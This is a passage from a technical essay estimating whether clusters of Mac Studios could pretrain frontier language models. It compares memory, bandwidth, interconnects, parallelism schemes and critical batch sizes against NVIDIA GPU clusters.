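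*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took this much further. The system keeps all the weights, gradients and running averages in ordinary memory and uses the GPU only for computation. While the GPU works on one layer, the weights of the next layer arrive and the gradients of the previous one leave. The main processor runs the optimizer. Using one H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 1.5 TB of ordinary memory, the team trained a model with 120 billion parameters. The system needed only 12 bytes per parameter because it kept no 32-bit copy of the weights. *Horizon-LM* (2026), which describes a very similar system, reached the same size on the same hardware and found that ordinary memory, not the GPU's, limited the model's size.

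The speed is respectable for a single chip. On a GH200, which joins an H100-class GPU to its processor by a fast link, Yuan and colleagues sustained 284 TFLOP/s when training a seven-billion-parameter model and more than 250 with a 32-billion-parameter one, about a quarter of the chip's peak. Even an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory, trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens per second. Turning off the double buffers, which let the system move data and calculate at the same time, reduced the speed by 31%.

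But at 250 TFLOP/s, the 32-billion-parameter model would train on about 1,300 tokens per second, so a trillion tokens would take 24 years. Yuan and colleagues present their system as a tool for fine-tuning and similar work, and it makes sense for those uses.

In *OOM* (November 2026), Yang, Lin and colleagues described a system for training mixture-of-experts models that decides which experts to keep on the GPUs and which to keep in ordinary memory. On a server with four H100s, they trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, while MegaTrain and two other systems ran out of memory on the same model. A smaller Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters and three billion active, took 5.02 seconds per step on 32 passages of about 4,000 tokens each. That is roughly 26,000 tokens per second, which uses only about 12% of the four GPUs' peak computing speed. At this rate, training the smaller model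 on 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, would take 18 years, even though it has less than a tenth as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3.

These systems weaken one of the better arguments for training on a Mac. Feng and colleagues found that Macs trained more slowly than NVIDIA cards when the model fitted on the card, but faster when it didn't. The RTX 4090 is a much faster chip than the M2 Ultra, but it trained GPT-2 XL more slowly when it had to keep part of the model in ordinary memory. The study used ZeRO-Offload, and offloading has improved a lot since. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on an A100, the datacenter GPU before the H100, MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as an older program from the ZeRO family.

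A Mac's processor and GPU share all of its memory, so there is no second pool to offload to, but it can offload to its internal drive. Apple advertises storage up to twice as fast as the previous Mac Studio's, and Yuan and colleagues give a speed of 5–14 GB/s for drives of this general kind. If each of the four Macs' drives ran at 10 GB/s, reading all 10.7 TB of DeepSeek-V3's training state and writing it back would take about nine minutes.

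The arithmetic would take longer than moving the data to and from the drives. For most of its run DeepSeek used batches of about 63 million tokens, and four Macs at 40% utilisation would need 20 hours to compute the gradient for one of them. The software would have to split the batch into pieces and go back to the drives for each piece, but even 50 full exchanges per step would take under eight hours, and the GPUs could keep working during most of that time. No one seems to have built such a system for Macs, and writing so much data would wear out the drives. Still, the estimate suggests that a shortage of memory alone wouldn't stop four Macs from training DeepSeek-V3, although the training would take more than 500 years.

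### Capacity and bandwidth

Capacity is how much data the memory holds. Bandwidth is how much data the chip can read or write each second. The M5 Ultra has more memory than any NVIDIA chip but reads it more slowly. The M5 Ultra takes about 0.43 seconds to read all of its memory once, while the H100 takes about 0.024 seconds to read all of its own.

Whether this matters depends on arithmetic intensity, which NVIDIA defines as the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the minimum intensity at which it can reach that speed. For the H100, 989 TFLOP/s divided by 3.35 TB/s is 295 operations per byte, a figure also given in ZeroEntropy's *Arithmetic Intensity*. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed to at most the intensity multiplied by the bandwidth. The table gives the same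 ratio for other chips, using their 16-bit speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Operations per byte needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 0.82 TB/s | 35 |
| M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | about 100 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 288 GB | about 8 TB/s | about 310 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB | 20–22 TB/s | about 200 |

The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's specifications for a 40,000-chip site and from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Rubin reads memory about 17 times as fast as the M5 Ultra.

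Writing a reply for one user is at the bottom of this scale, at about one operation per byte, because the chip performs one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte weight.

Training has a much higher intensity because many tokens share each weight. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) counts the data moved in one matrix multiplication, assuming that the chip reads each weight and input once and writes each output once. Multiplying an *M* × *K* matrix by a *K* × *N* matrix takes 2*MNK* operations and moves *MK* + *KN* + *MN* numbers. With 4,096 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, that is about 1,370 operations per byte in 16-bit arithmetic, far above what any of these chips needs.

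High arithmetic intensity is harder to reach with mixture-of-experts models, because the router divides the tokens among experts. In DeepSeek-V3 each token goes to eight of 256 experts, so a passage of 4,096 tokens gives each expert only 128 on average. An expert's matrices measure 7,168 by 2,048, and with 128 tokens the intensity is about 120, which is just enough for an M5 Ultra but well short of what an H100 needs. The H100 would have to process about three such passages together, which is easy when a batch contains thousands of them.

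Low memory bandwidth slows a Mac most during the optimizer's update, which moves about 28 bytes per parameter and does very little arithmetic on them. For a 32-billion-parameter model, which fills the Mac's memory, the update would take about 0.75 seconds, while computing the gradient for a million tokens would take over an hour. The Mac's bandwidth is low compared with an H100's but high relative to its own arithmetic speed, so memory bandwidth would seldom limit pretraining on a Mac.

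### More memory than the arithmetic can use

One Mac has more memory than six H100s, which helps anyone fine-tuning a large model on only a few machines, but it doesn't make the work fast. Huang and colleagues could fit 12 passages of 2,048 tokens at a time on each Mac and only one on an H100, yet four M3 Ultras together processed 1,210 tokens per second, compared with 1,045 for the single H100. The test also seems to have used 32-bit numbers, which the H100 processes at a small fraction of its 16-bit speed.

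Pretraining would leave most of the Mac's memory unused. A common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per parameter, and developers now often use many more. By that rule, the 32-billion-parameter model that just fits on one M5 Ultra would take 80 years to train at 40% utilisation. In 100 days the machine could train a model of about 1.9 billion parameters, whose training state would take up 30 GB of the 512 GB of memory. A mixture-of-experts model would use more of the memory, because extra experts add parameters without adding arithmetic for each token, but training time would limit its active parameters in the same way.

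The mismatch is larger in a cluster. DeepSeek-V3's training state takes at most 21 Macs to hold, but finishing the run in 100 days takes the computing power of 7,800. Split among 7,800 Macs, the state is 1.4 GB each, which any Mac on sale could hold. DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs had about 164 TB of memory, 15 times the 10.7 TB that the state takes up at 16 bytes per parameter. Memory is therefore not what rules out pretraining on Macs. But a Mac that holds only 1.4 GB of the state can do almost nothing on its own, so it has to exchange weights, gradients or intermediate results with the others throughout every training step.

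## How much data the machines must exchange, and how fast their links are

How much data the machines exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. They can give each machine different text, a slice of every layer, a group of whole layers or some of the experts. For DeepSeek-V3 on four Macs, the method that exchanges the most data moves more than a hundred times as much as the one that exchanges the least, so the same cables can be much too slow for one method and fast enough for another.

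### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every machine has its own copy of the model. Once per step, the machines combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every machine with the sum of them all.

A ring is an economical way to do this. Suppose four machines each cut their gradient into four pieces. Machine 1 sends its first piece to machine 2, which adds its own first piece and passes the total to machine 3, and so on. The other pieces start from the other machines at the same time, so every link is busy. After three rounds, each machine has the complete sum for one piece, and three more rounds carry the finished pieces to all the others. Each machine has then received six quarter-sized pieces, or 1.5 times the size of the gradient. With *N* machines, each receives

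2(*N* − 1)/*N* × the size of the gradient

which is close to twice the gradient when *N* is large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this is the minimum, unless the network's own switches do some of the adding.

In data parallelism, the amount of data the machines exchange per step doesn't depend on how much text they process. A model with nine billion parameters has 36 GB of gradients in 32-bit form, whether each machine has processed one passage or a thousand. Engineers can therefore reduce the share of time spent on communication by giving each machine more text per step, until larger batches stop helping the model.

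With full sharding, each machine must fetch the weights it lacks from the others just before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, put the traffic at 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. This traffic also recurs for every microbatch, the part of a batch that a machine processes at once, instead of once per step.

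Tensor parallelism gives each machine a slice of every weight matrix. With four machines, each multiplies by a quarter of the matrix and gets a partial result, and an all-reduce adds the four results together. A standard layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block, which is the part that mixture-of-experts models split into experts. Each part needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. If *t* machines process *S* tokens together and the model represents each token by *h* numbers, Fan and colleagues' formula gives

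4*Sh*(1 − 1/*t*)

numbers per machine for the feed-forward block. Attention needs about the same again. This traffic grows with the amount of text, so larger batches don't make it any lighter. It is also hard to hide, because the next multiplication can't start until the sum is ready.

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a group of consecutive layers. The first machine runs a passage through its layers and sends the result to the second, and the gradients return along the same path in the backward pass. The machines exchange only the activations and gradients at the boundaries between groups. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives the size of the activations as the number of tokens times *h* times the bytes per number, where *h* is how many numbers represent each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 7,168 numbers per token, so the activations for a passage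 of 4,096 tokens take 59 MB in 16-bit form.

The drawback is that the last machine has nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches it, and the machines run out of work one by one at the end of the step. With *p* machines and *m* microbatches, each machine is idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the step. Four machines are idle 43% of the time with four microbatches, but only 3% with 100.

Expert parallelism gives each machine some of the experts. The software sends each token's activations to the machines that hold its experts, and those machines send back their results. If a machine starts with *S* tokens and each uses *k* experts, the formula in *Piper* (2026) works out at

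2*Skh*(*N* − 1)/*N*

bytes for the outward trip with 16-bit numbers. The results take up as much again, and the backward pass repeats both exchanges.

Expert parallelism works well for large groups of machines because it sends each token to at most *k* of them, however large the group, whereas tensor parallelism sends every token's activations to every machine. With only four machines and eight active experts per token, most tokens must go to nearly every machine. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that the traffic can then be as high as with tensor parallelism.

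### Keeping the heaviest traffic on the fastest links

The largest runs combine several of these methods because each has a limit. Ordinary data parallelism needs the whole model on every chip, tensor parallelism needs very fast links, and a pipeline can't have more stages than the model has layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism with context parallelism, which divides a long passage among several GPUs. Meta kept the tensor-parallel groups inside servers of eight GPUs, where the links are fastest. Data parallelism communicates least often, so it could use the slower network across the datacenter.

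Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA followed the same principle with newer hardware. They placed each group of GPUs that shares experts inside one 72-GPU rack, using 64 of the 72, so that tokens never left the rack on their way to an expert. Some expert weights had to cross the slower network between racks. But the weights each layer will need are known in advance, so the software requests them one expert layer early and they arrive while the GPUs are still busy. On 12,288 GPUs, a model with two trillion parameters trained at 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU. Tripling the number of GPUs from 4,096 reduced the speed per GPU by only 2%.

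### How the links compare

Network speeds are usually given in gigabits per second (Gb/s), and eight gigabits make one gigabyte. The table below converts them to gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction. InfiniBand is a type of network common in supercomputers, and NVLink is NVIDIA's connection between GPUs in the same server or rack. The 900 GB/s usually quoted for NVLink on an H100 is the total for both directions.

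| Link | Nominal speed (GB/s each way) | Measured between Macs (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gigabit Ethernet | 1.25 | 1.21–1.23 |
| Thunderbolt 5, one cable | 10 | about 2.5 |
| Thunderbolt 5, six cables between two Macs | 60 | about 12.5 |
| 400-gigabit InfiniBand, per H100 | 50 | – |
| NVLink, per H100 | 450 | – |

Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues (2026) report the Ethernet measurement in *MCCL*. They work at Skywalker Sound, a film-sound studio with more than 200 Mac Studios that are often idle at night, and wrote software to train models on them. Huang and colleagues made the Thunderbolt measurements on M3 Ultras.

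Apple advertises Thunderbolt 5 at up to 120 Gb/s, or 15 GB/s. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Thunderbolt 5 can be faster or not* (2024) explains that this speed is available in only one direction, in a mode meant mainly for displays, and leaves 40 Gb/s in the other. Machines in training send and receive at the same time, so the relevant speed is 80 Gb/s each way.

Huang and colleagues measured only about a quarter of that, roughly 20 Gb/s per cable. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, puts the practical speed at 50–60 Gb/s but doesn't describe how he measured it. Hellas' *Bonus Round I*, which reports tests between a MacBook and a Linux computer, offers one possible reason for such differences. With Apple's RDMA, common test programs stop timing when data leaves the sender's queue, before it arrives, so they can report a higher speed than the cable achieved. Huang and colleagues'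 figures are safer to use because the training time on their cluster agrees with them.

An H100 does about eight times as much arithmetic per second as an M5 Ultra, so it needs about eight times the bandwidth to stay equally busy. Its InfiniBand connection is 40 times as fast as a Mac's Ethernet port but only four times as fast as six Thunderbolt cables combined. Relative to its arithmetic speed, a Mac using all six cables therefore has about twice the bandwidth that an H100 has over InfiniBand, assuming that the M5 Ultra's ports perform like the M3 Ultra's. However, those cables can connect the Mac to very few other machines.

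### Connecting Macs to one another

Since macOS 26.2, Macs with Thunderbolt 5 have supported RDMA (remote direct memory access). RDMA copies data directly from one machine's memory to another's, avoiding most of the work that the processor and operating system do for ordinary network traffic. Apple's open-source library JACCL uses RDMA for operations such as the all-reduce, and MLX uses JACCL for training.

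The main benefit is a shorter fixed delay on each message, called latency. Huang and colleagues measured a latency of 21 microseconds over Thunderbolt and 211 over Ethernet. Lower latency helps most when several Macs run a model together with tensor parallelism, because they exchange messages of a few kilobytes at every layer for each new token. In training, one all-reduce of 59 MB takes about 40 milliseconds on four Macs, so saving 0.2 milliseconds makes almost no difference.

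A Thunderbolt cable joins exactly two Macs, and RDMA can't route data through one Mac to reach another, according to Apple's developer note *TN3205*. In a mesh, one of the two arrangements Apple's software supports, every Mac has a direct cable to every other, so four Macs need six cables. A Mac Studio has six ports, which would limit a mesh to seven Macs at most, but Sasso and colleagues put the limit at about six.

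In a ring, each Mac connects only to its two neighbours. A ring can include more Macs than a mesh, and spare ports can hold a second or third cable to each neighbour. But the application has to forward data for a more distant Mac through the ones between. Apple told developers in June 2026 that JACCL picks the method for each message, using the mesh when latency matters and the ring when bandwidth does.

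Datacenters avoid these problems by cabling each machine to a switch, which passes its data on to any other machine. As far as Geerling could tell in late 2025, no Thunderbolt 5 switch existed. Without one, connecting each of 7,800 Macs directly to every other would take about 30 million cables and 7,799 ports per Mac. A large cluster would therefore have to use Ethernet, through either the built-in port or a faster adapter on a Thunderbolt port, which Sasso and colleagues haven't tested.

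The software is also new. Geerling, who used prerelease versions, had to reboot his cluster of four Macs repeatedly, and the Hellas tests often froze the MacBook's operating system.

### Fine-tuning on four Macs

Huang and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of training over Thunderbolt. They connected four M3 Ultra Mac Studios in a mesh and fine-tuned all the weights of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with data parallelism.

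They made three changes to Apple's software. They let two Macs use several cables at once (two per pair in a mesh of four). They kept a group of processor threads running permanently, because a single thread couldn't feed data to several cables fast enough. They also started sending gradients before the backward pass had finished.

The table shows all-reduce speeds in Gb/s for 64 MiB of data, calculated as data size divided by time. The last column shows the speeds with as many cables as each arrangement allows.

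| Macs | 10-gigabit Ethernet | Thunderbolt, Apple's JACCL | Thunderbolt, modified JACCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2 | 10.7 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 11.6 |

With four Macs, Apple's version was no faster over Thunderbolt than over the built-in Ethernet port. The processor also limited the speed, because it has to add up the incoming numbers. Huang and colleagues describe a version of JACCL that always uses the mesh for an all-reduce and sends each Mac's full data to every other Mac. The ring that Apple has since described should suit gradients better. A ring of four Macs with three 20 Gb/s cables to each neighbour could in theory reach 40 Gb/s, but Apple gave no measured speed.

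Huang and colleagues then timed complete training steps, with one passage of 17,408 tokens on each Mac.

| Arrangement | Seconds per step | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One Mac | 66 | 264 |
| Four Macs, one cable per pair | 122 | 571 |
| Four Macs, two cables per pair | 95 | 736 |
| Four Macs, one cable per pair, sending early | 90 | 776 |
| Four Macs, two cables per pair, sending early | 74 | 936 |

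These times can be compared with what the link speeds predict. The 36 GB of gradients are 288 gigabits. Huang and colleagues' software reached 5.8 Gb/s with one cable per pair and 11.6 Gb/s with two, so the exchange should take about 50 seconds with one cable and 25 with two. Without early sending, the steps took 122 and 95 seconds. Each Mac needs 66 seconds for its own arithmetic, which leaves 56 and 29 seconds for the exchange. The predictions are within about 15% of these times.

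### Sending data during the arithmetic

The machines can start exchanging gradients before the backward pass finishes, because it produces the last layer's gradients long before the first layer's. Macs are well suited to this because the CPU handles the exchange while the GPU does the training arithmetic.

At best, a step then takes as long as the arithmetic or the exchange, whichever is longer, instead of the sum of the two. This can at most halve the step, when the two take about the same time. Gradients also don't exist until the backward pass begins, so the exchange can overlap with only about two-thirds of the arithmetic, or about 44 of the 66 seconds in Huang and colleagues' test. The 50-second exchange over one cable doesn't fit into that time, and the step took 24 seconds longer than on a single Mac. The 25-second exchange over two cables does fit, and the step took only 8 seconds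 longer.

Sasso and colleagues got similar results on ordinary Ethernet. They connected 24 Mac Studios with M4 Max chips to one switch and trained an image model with 113.5 million parameters. The gradients totaled 454 MB, and exchanging them took about 0.74 seconds. But nearly all of the exchange happened during the backward pass, so it added only 0.055 seconds to a 1.29-second step. The cluster trained about 23 times as fast as one Mac, or 95.9% of the ideal 24-fold speedup.

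However, the model was only about an eightieth of the size of the Qwen model, and each Mac processed 256 images per step. With another small model and only 64 images per Mac, the backward pass was too short for the exchange to finish during it, and the step time rose from 227 to 305 milliseconds.

These results are encouraging for pretraining a model that fits on each Mac. Arithmetic and gradient traffic both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on the model's size. At 11.6 Gb/s, four M5 Ultras would spend as long on arithmetic as on exchanging 16-bit gradients if each processed about 11,000 tokens per step. With a batch of a million tokens, each Mac would process 250,000, and the exchange would add less than 5% to the time per step even without early sending.

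Models that need full sharding are harder to train over these links. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each of the four Macs would receive about 450 GB per microbatch, which would take around three and a half minutes at the same link speed. Each Mac would have to process about 17,000 tokens per microbatch for the arithmetic to take as long as the transfer.

### The comparison with an H100

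On short texts, Huang and colleagues' four Macs reached 1,210 tokens per second, compared with 1,045 for one H100 and 3,830 for four. Comparing four of each misleadingly suggests that a Mac is almost a third as fast as an H100.

Huang and colleagues give their memory requirements and chip speeds for 32-bit numbers, and the H100's result is consistent with training at that precision. Processing 1,045 tokens per second with nine billion parameters takes about 56 TFLOP/s, which is 84% of the H100's peak for 32-bit numbers but less than 6% of its peak for 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, one H100 would process about 7,300 tokens per second, six times as many as the four M3 Ultras did. The M3 Ultra has no faster 16-bit mode. Four M5 Ultras at the same utilisation would process about 3,600 tokens per second.

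Sasso and colleagues found that, with full 32-bit multiplication, one A100 trained their image model 1.7 times as fast as one M4 Max Mac. With TF32, which rounds the inputs so that the A100 can use its matrix units, the A100 was 5.5 times as fast as the Mac. They expect 16-bit numbers to widen the gap further.

### DeepSeek-V3 on four Macs, and on 7,800

Suppose the four M5 Ultra Macs can keep whatever part of DeepSeek-V3's training state doesn't fit in memory on their drives without causing delays. At 40% utilisation, they need about five seconds of arithmetic for a 4,096-token passage.

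With tensor parallelism, each of the model's 61 layers requires four all-reduces of 59 MB. That adds up to 14.3 GB per passage, which would take about 10 seconds to exchange at 11.6 Gb/s, or 20 seconds at the 5.6 Gb/s that Apple's software reached in the same test. Even at the higher speed, the Macs would spend twice as long exchanging data as calculating, so training would take about 1,650 years instead of the 530 needed for the arithmetic alone. If the GPUs worked on one passage while the links carried data for another, each passage would still take 10 seconds.

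A pipeline would avoid almost all of this delay. Each Mac would hold about 15 layers and pass 59 MB to its neighbour for each passage, which takes 0.02 seconds over one cable. The backward pass would send the same amount back. DeepSeek's batches contained about 15,000 passages, so the time spent filling and emptying the pipeline would be negligible. The four Macs would still need 530 years to do the arithmetic.

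A cluster of 7,800 Macs could do the arithmetic in 100 days, but it would have to use Ethernet, which would make expert parallelism, the method DeepSeek used, slow. In each of the 58 layers that have experts, a token's activations go to as many as eight machines and come back, and the backward pass repeats the round trip. This traffic can reach 27 MB per token, which takes about 21 milliseconds over 10-gigabit Ethernet. One Mac does the arithmetic for a token in 4.5 milliseconds. DeepSeek had a far faster network between its servers and still reported that this traffic took about as long as the arithmetic, so it wrote software to do both at once.

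A single Mac has enough memory to hold one layer of DeepSeek-V3 with all its experts, which has about 11.5 billion parameters and 184 GB of training state. Another possible arrangement is therefore a pipeline of 61 Macs that each hold one layer, so no token would have to leave a machine to reach its experts. The cluster would have about 128 such pipelines, each processing 120 passages per step.

The arithmetic for one step would take 37 seconds, or 55 with the idle time in such a long pipeline. The 128 Macs with the same layer would also have to combine 23 GB of gradients, which would take another 37 seconds over Ethernet. According to Sasso and colleagues' model of their network, a ring this size could run at nearly full speed if the software sends gradients in pieces of at least 50 MB. Depending on how much of the exchange fits into the idle time, a step would take 55–92 seconds and the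 whole run five to eight months.

This is only a theoretical estimate, and Sasso and colleagues know of no PyTorch training cluster of Macs larger than their own, which has 24. The estimate also relies on DeepSeek's large batches, which give each of the 7,800 Macs about 8,000 tokens per step. The same batch divided among 1.2 million Macs would give each one about 50 tokens.

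## How many machines can usefully work on one training run

Splitting a batch among 1.2 million Macs gives each only about 50 tokens. A larger batch would give each Mac more, but increasing the batch size reduces the number of gradient steps needed only up to a point. This limits how many machines can help with one run.

### Why the steps come one after another

Each update changes the weights, and therefore the gradient of the loss, so the steps have to run in order. If one group of Macs computed the gradient for one batch while another group computed it for the next, both would have to start from the same weights. Together they would have done one step with a batch twice as large, not two steps.

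Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 steps. To finish in 100 days, each step must take no more than 37 seconds. To go faster, engineers can divide each step among more machines, or use larger batches and take fewer steps.

Larger batches help because they reduce noise in the gradient. A batch is a sample of the training text, so its gradient is an estimate of the gradient over all the text. Suppose the true gradient for one weight is 1, and the gradients from single passages scatter around it with a standard deviation of 100. The average over *B* passages is off by about 100/√*B*. With 100 passages the error is 10, so the update is mostly noise. With 10,000 passages the error is 1, as large as the gradient itself. With a million it is 0.1, and adding another million passages hardly improves the update.

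McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula for the batch size at which the benefit starts to fade, the gradient noise scale:

*B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ = tr(*H*Σ)/(*G*ᵀ*HG*)

Here *G* is the true gradient, Σ describes how the gradients of single examples vary, and *H* describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If the gradient changes equally fast whichever direction the weights move, *H* cancels out and leaves tr(Σ)/|*G*|². This is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In the one-weight example, it is 100²/1², or 10,000 passages.

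With the best learning rate for each batch size, one step then reduces the loss by

Δ*L* = Δ*L*ₘₐₓ/(1 + *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ/*B*)

where Δ*L*ₘₐₓ is the improvement from a gradient with no noise at all. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of that.

Over a whole run, the same reasoning gives a trade-off between the number of steps *S* and the amount of data *D* needed to reach a given loss:

*S* = *S*ₘᵢₙ(1 + *B*꜀ᵣᵢₜ/*B*)

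*D* = *D*ₘᵢₙ(1 + *B*/*B*꜀ᵣᵢₜ)

*B*꜀ᵣᵢₜ is the critical batch size, which should roughly equal the noise scale averaged over the run.

| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Steps ÷ minimum | Data ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 5.5 and needs 1.8 times as much data. Another tenfold increase cuts the number of steps by less than half and needs 5.5 times as much data and arithmetic.

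McCandlish and colleagues tested the noise scale on eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2, and it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale also grew during training. As a model improves, the true gradient shrinks relative to the scatter, so finding the right direction takes more text.

### How large the critical batch is for language models

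The 2018 derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models have been trained with Adam or a close variant, AdamW. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption by measuring the critical batch directly. The researchers took copies of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They trained each copy for another two billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. For both models, this critical batch started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same pattern over time.

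This suggests starting with small batches and making them larger during training. When Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model this way, doubling the batch size twice, it reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps.

The similar results for the two OLMo models fit an earlier finding. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, varying model size and the amount of data separately. The critical batch size hardly changed with model size but grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) also found that it depends on the amount of data and not on model size. They quote the earlier team's formula as 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the amount of data.

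For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of about 35 million tokens. But Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch as the one that needs 20% more data than a small batch, while the 2018 definition allows 100% more. On the 2018 curve, their 35 million would correspond to a critical batch of about 180 million tokens. DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens would then need about 36% more data than the minimum, which seems reasonable in exchange for far fewer steps.

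Other researchers have looked for the optimal batch, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes this from the critical batch, which concerns the trade-off between data and training time. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several formulas for the optimal batch. The table applies them to 14.8 trillion tokens, using passages of 4,096 tokens for the formulas that depend on passage length.

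| Formula | Optimal batch (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | 14 |
| Schaipp | 19 |
| DeepSeek, fitted for an earlier model | 99 |

These estimates differ by a factor of seven, and all of them extrapolate a long way. The critical-batch formula has the same weakness, because the experiments behind it stopped at about 25 billion tokens, about 1/600 of DeepSeek-V3's training data.

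Schaipp also raises a more basic objection. The 2018 equation implies that a batch of one example is always the most data-efficient, but in practice AdamW does worse when batches are too small. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The equation fitted their results well except at very small batches, and even there the loss differed little once they had tuned the training settings. The flaw matters little for a warehouse of Macs, where the batches would be too large.

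### Whether newer optimizers move the limit

Adam adjusts each weight separately, while Muon updates a layer's whole weight matrix together and evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), the company Essential AI compared Muon with AdamW at batch sizes up to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens to reach the same loss, and its disadvantage persisted or grew as the batches got larger. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that, for a 320-million-parameter model, Muon's advantage instead narrowed at the largest batches.

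NVIDIA's tests are the most relevant because they used much larger models and batches. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters. AdamW performed worse as the batches grew, while Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, still trained well with 100 million tokens per batch.

The larger batches may still have made the model slightly worse. Khona and colleagues used Muon to train a 30-billion-parameter model on three trillion tokens, with batches of 25, 50 and 75 million tokens. Its scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were 58.2, 56.8 and 55.6 respectively. Even the lowest of these beat AdamW, which scored 54.5 with batches of 25 million tokens. Most scores on other tests changed little with batch size. These runs took up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, so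 they don't show how large a batch a frontier run could use.

Mixture-of-experts models may also tolerate larger batches because each expert processes only some of the tokens. With eight of 256 experts active per token, a batch of 63 million tokens gives each expert about two million. The parts of the model that every token uses still receive the full batch, so the optimizer has to work at that batch size for them.

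### A batch divided among 1.2 million Macs

DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens consists of 15,360 passages of 4,096 tokens each. With 1.2 million Macs, about 78 machines would have to share each passage. Even with a batch of 100 million tokens, about 49 Macs would have to share each passage.

A pipeline can't solve this. If each pipeline had one Mac for each of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, there would be more pipelines than passages. A pipeline with a single passage has one Mac working and 60 waiting at any moment, so at least 98% of the cluster would be idle. To keep all 78 Macs busy on one passage, engineers have to divide the work inside each layer, which requires the machines to exchange data at every layer.

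xAI hasn't published Grok 4's dimensions, but DeepSeek-V3's show what this would cost. With tensor parallelism, each Mac would receive about 28 GB for every passage, which takes 23 seconds over 10-gigabit Ethernet. The 78 Macs would finish the arithmetic in 0.24 seconds. Expert parallelism moves much less data, but it would still take about 1.1 seconds, nearly five times as long as the arithmetic. A larger model does more arithmetic for each number it exchanges, so the gap would be narrower for a model the size of Grok 4.

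Datacenter chips have a milder version of the same problem. Finishing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 146,000 H100s, or 9.5 per passage with DeepSeek's batch size. That is only slightly more than one server holds, and the links inside the server are 360 times as fast as the Mac's Ethernet port. With B300s, fewer than four chips would share a passage, and they could all be in the same rack. Faster chips therefore need less communication to finish a run on time, and they also have better links.

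The alternative is to enlarge the batch to 4.9 billion tokens per step, so that each Mac has a passage of its own. If the critical batch is 180 million tokens, as the estimate for DeepSeek-V3's data suggests, training with this larger batch would take about 21 times as much data as DeepSeek used to reach the same loss. Each step would process 78 times as many tokens, but the number of steps would fall by less than a factor of four. A bigger run would use more data and so have a larger critical batch, but if the critical batch grows with the square root of the data, tripling the data raises it only 1.7 times.

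A cluster of 15,360 Macs could give each machine a whole passage without enlarging the batch, but the cluster would take 21 years to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Limits for the largest GPU clusters

GPU clusters should eventually run into these problems too, and in 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a mathematical model to estimate when. For each size of training run, their program tries different combinations of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism and picks the smallest cluster that can finish in three months.

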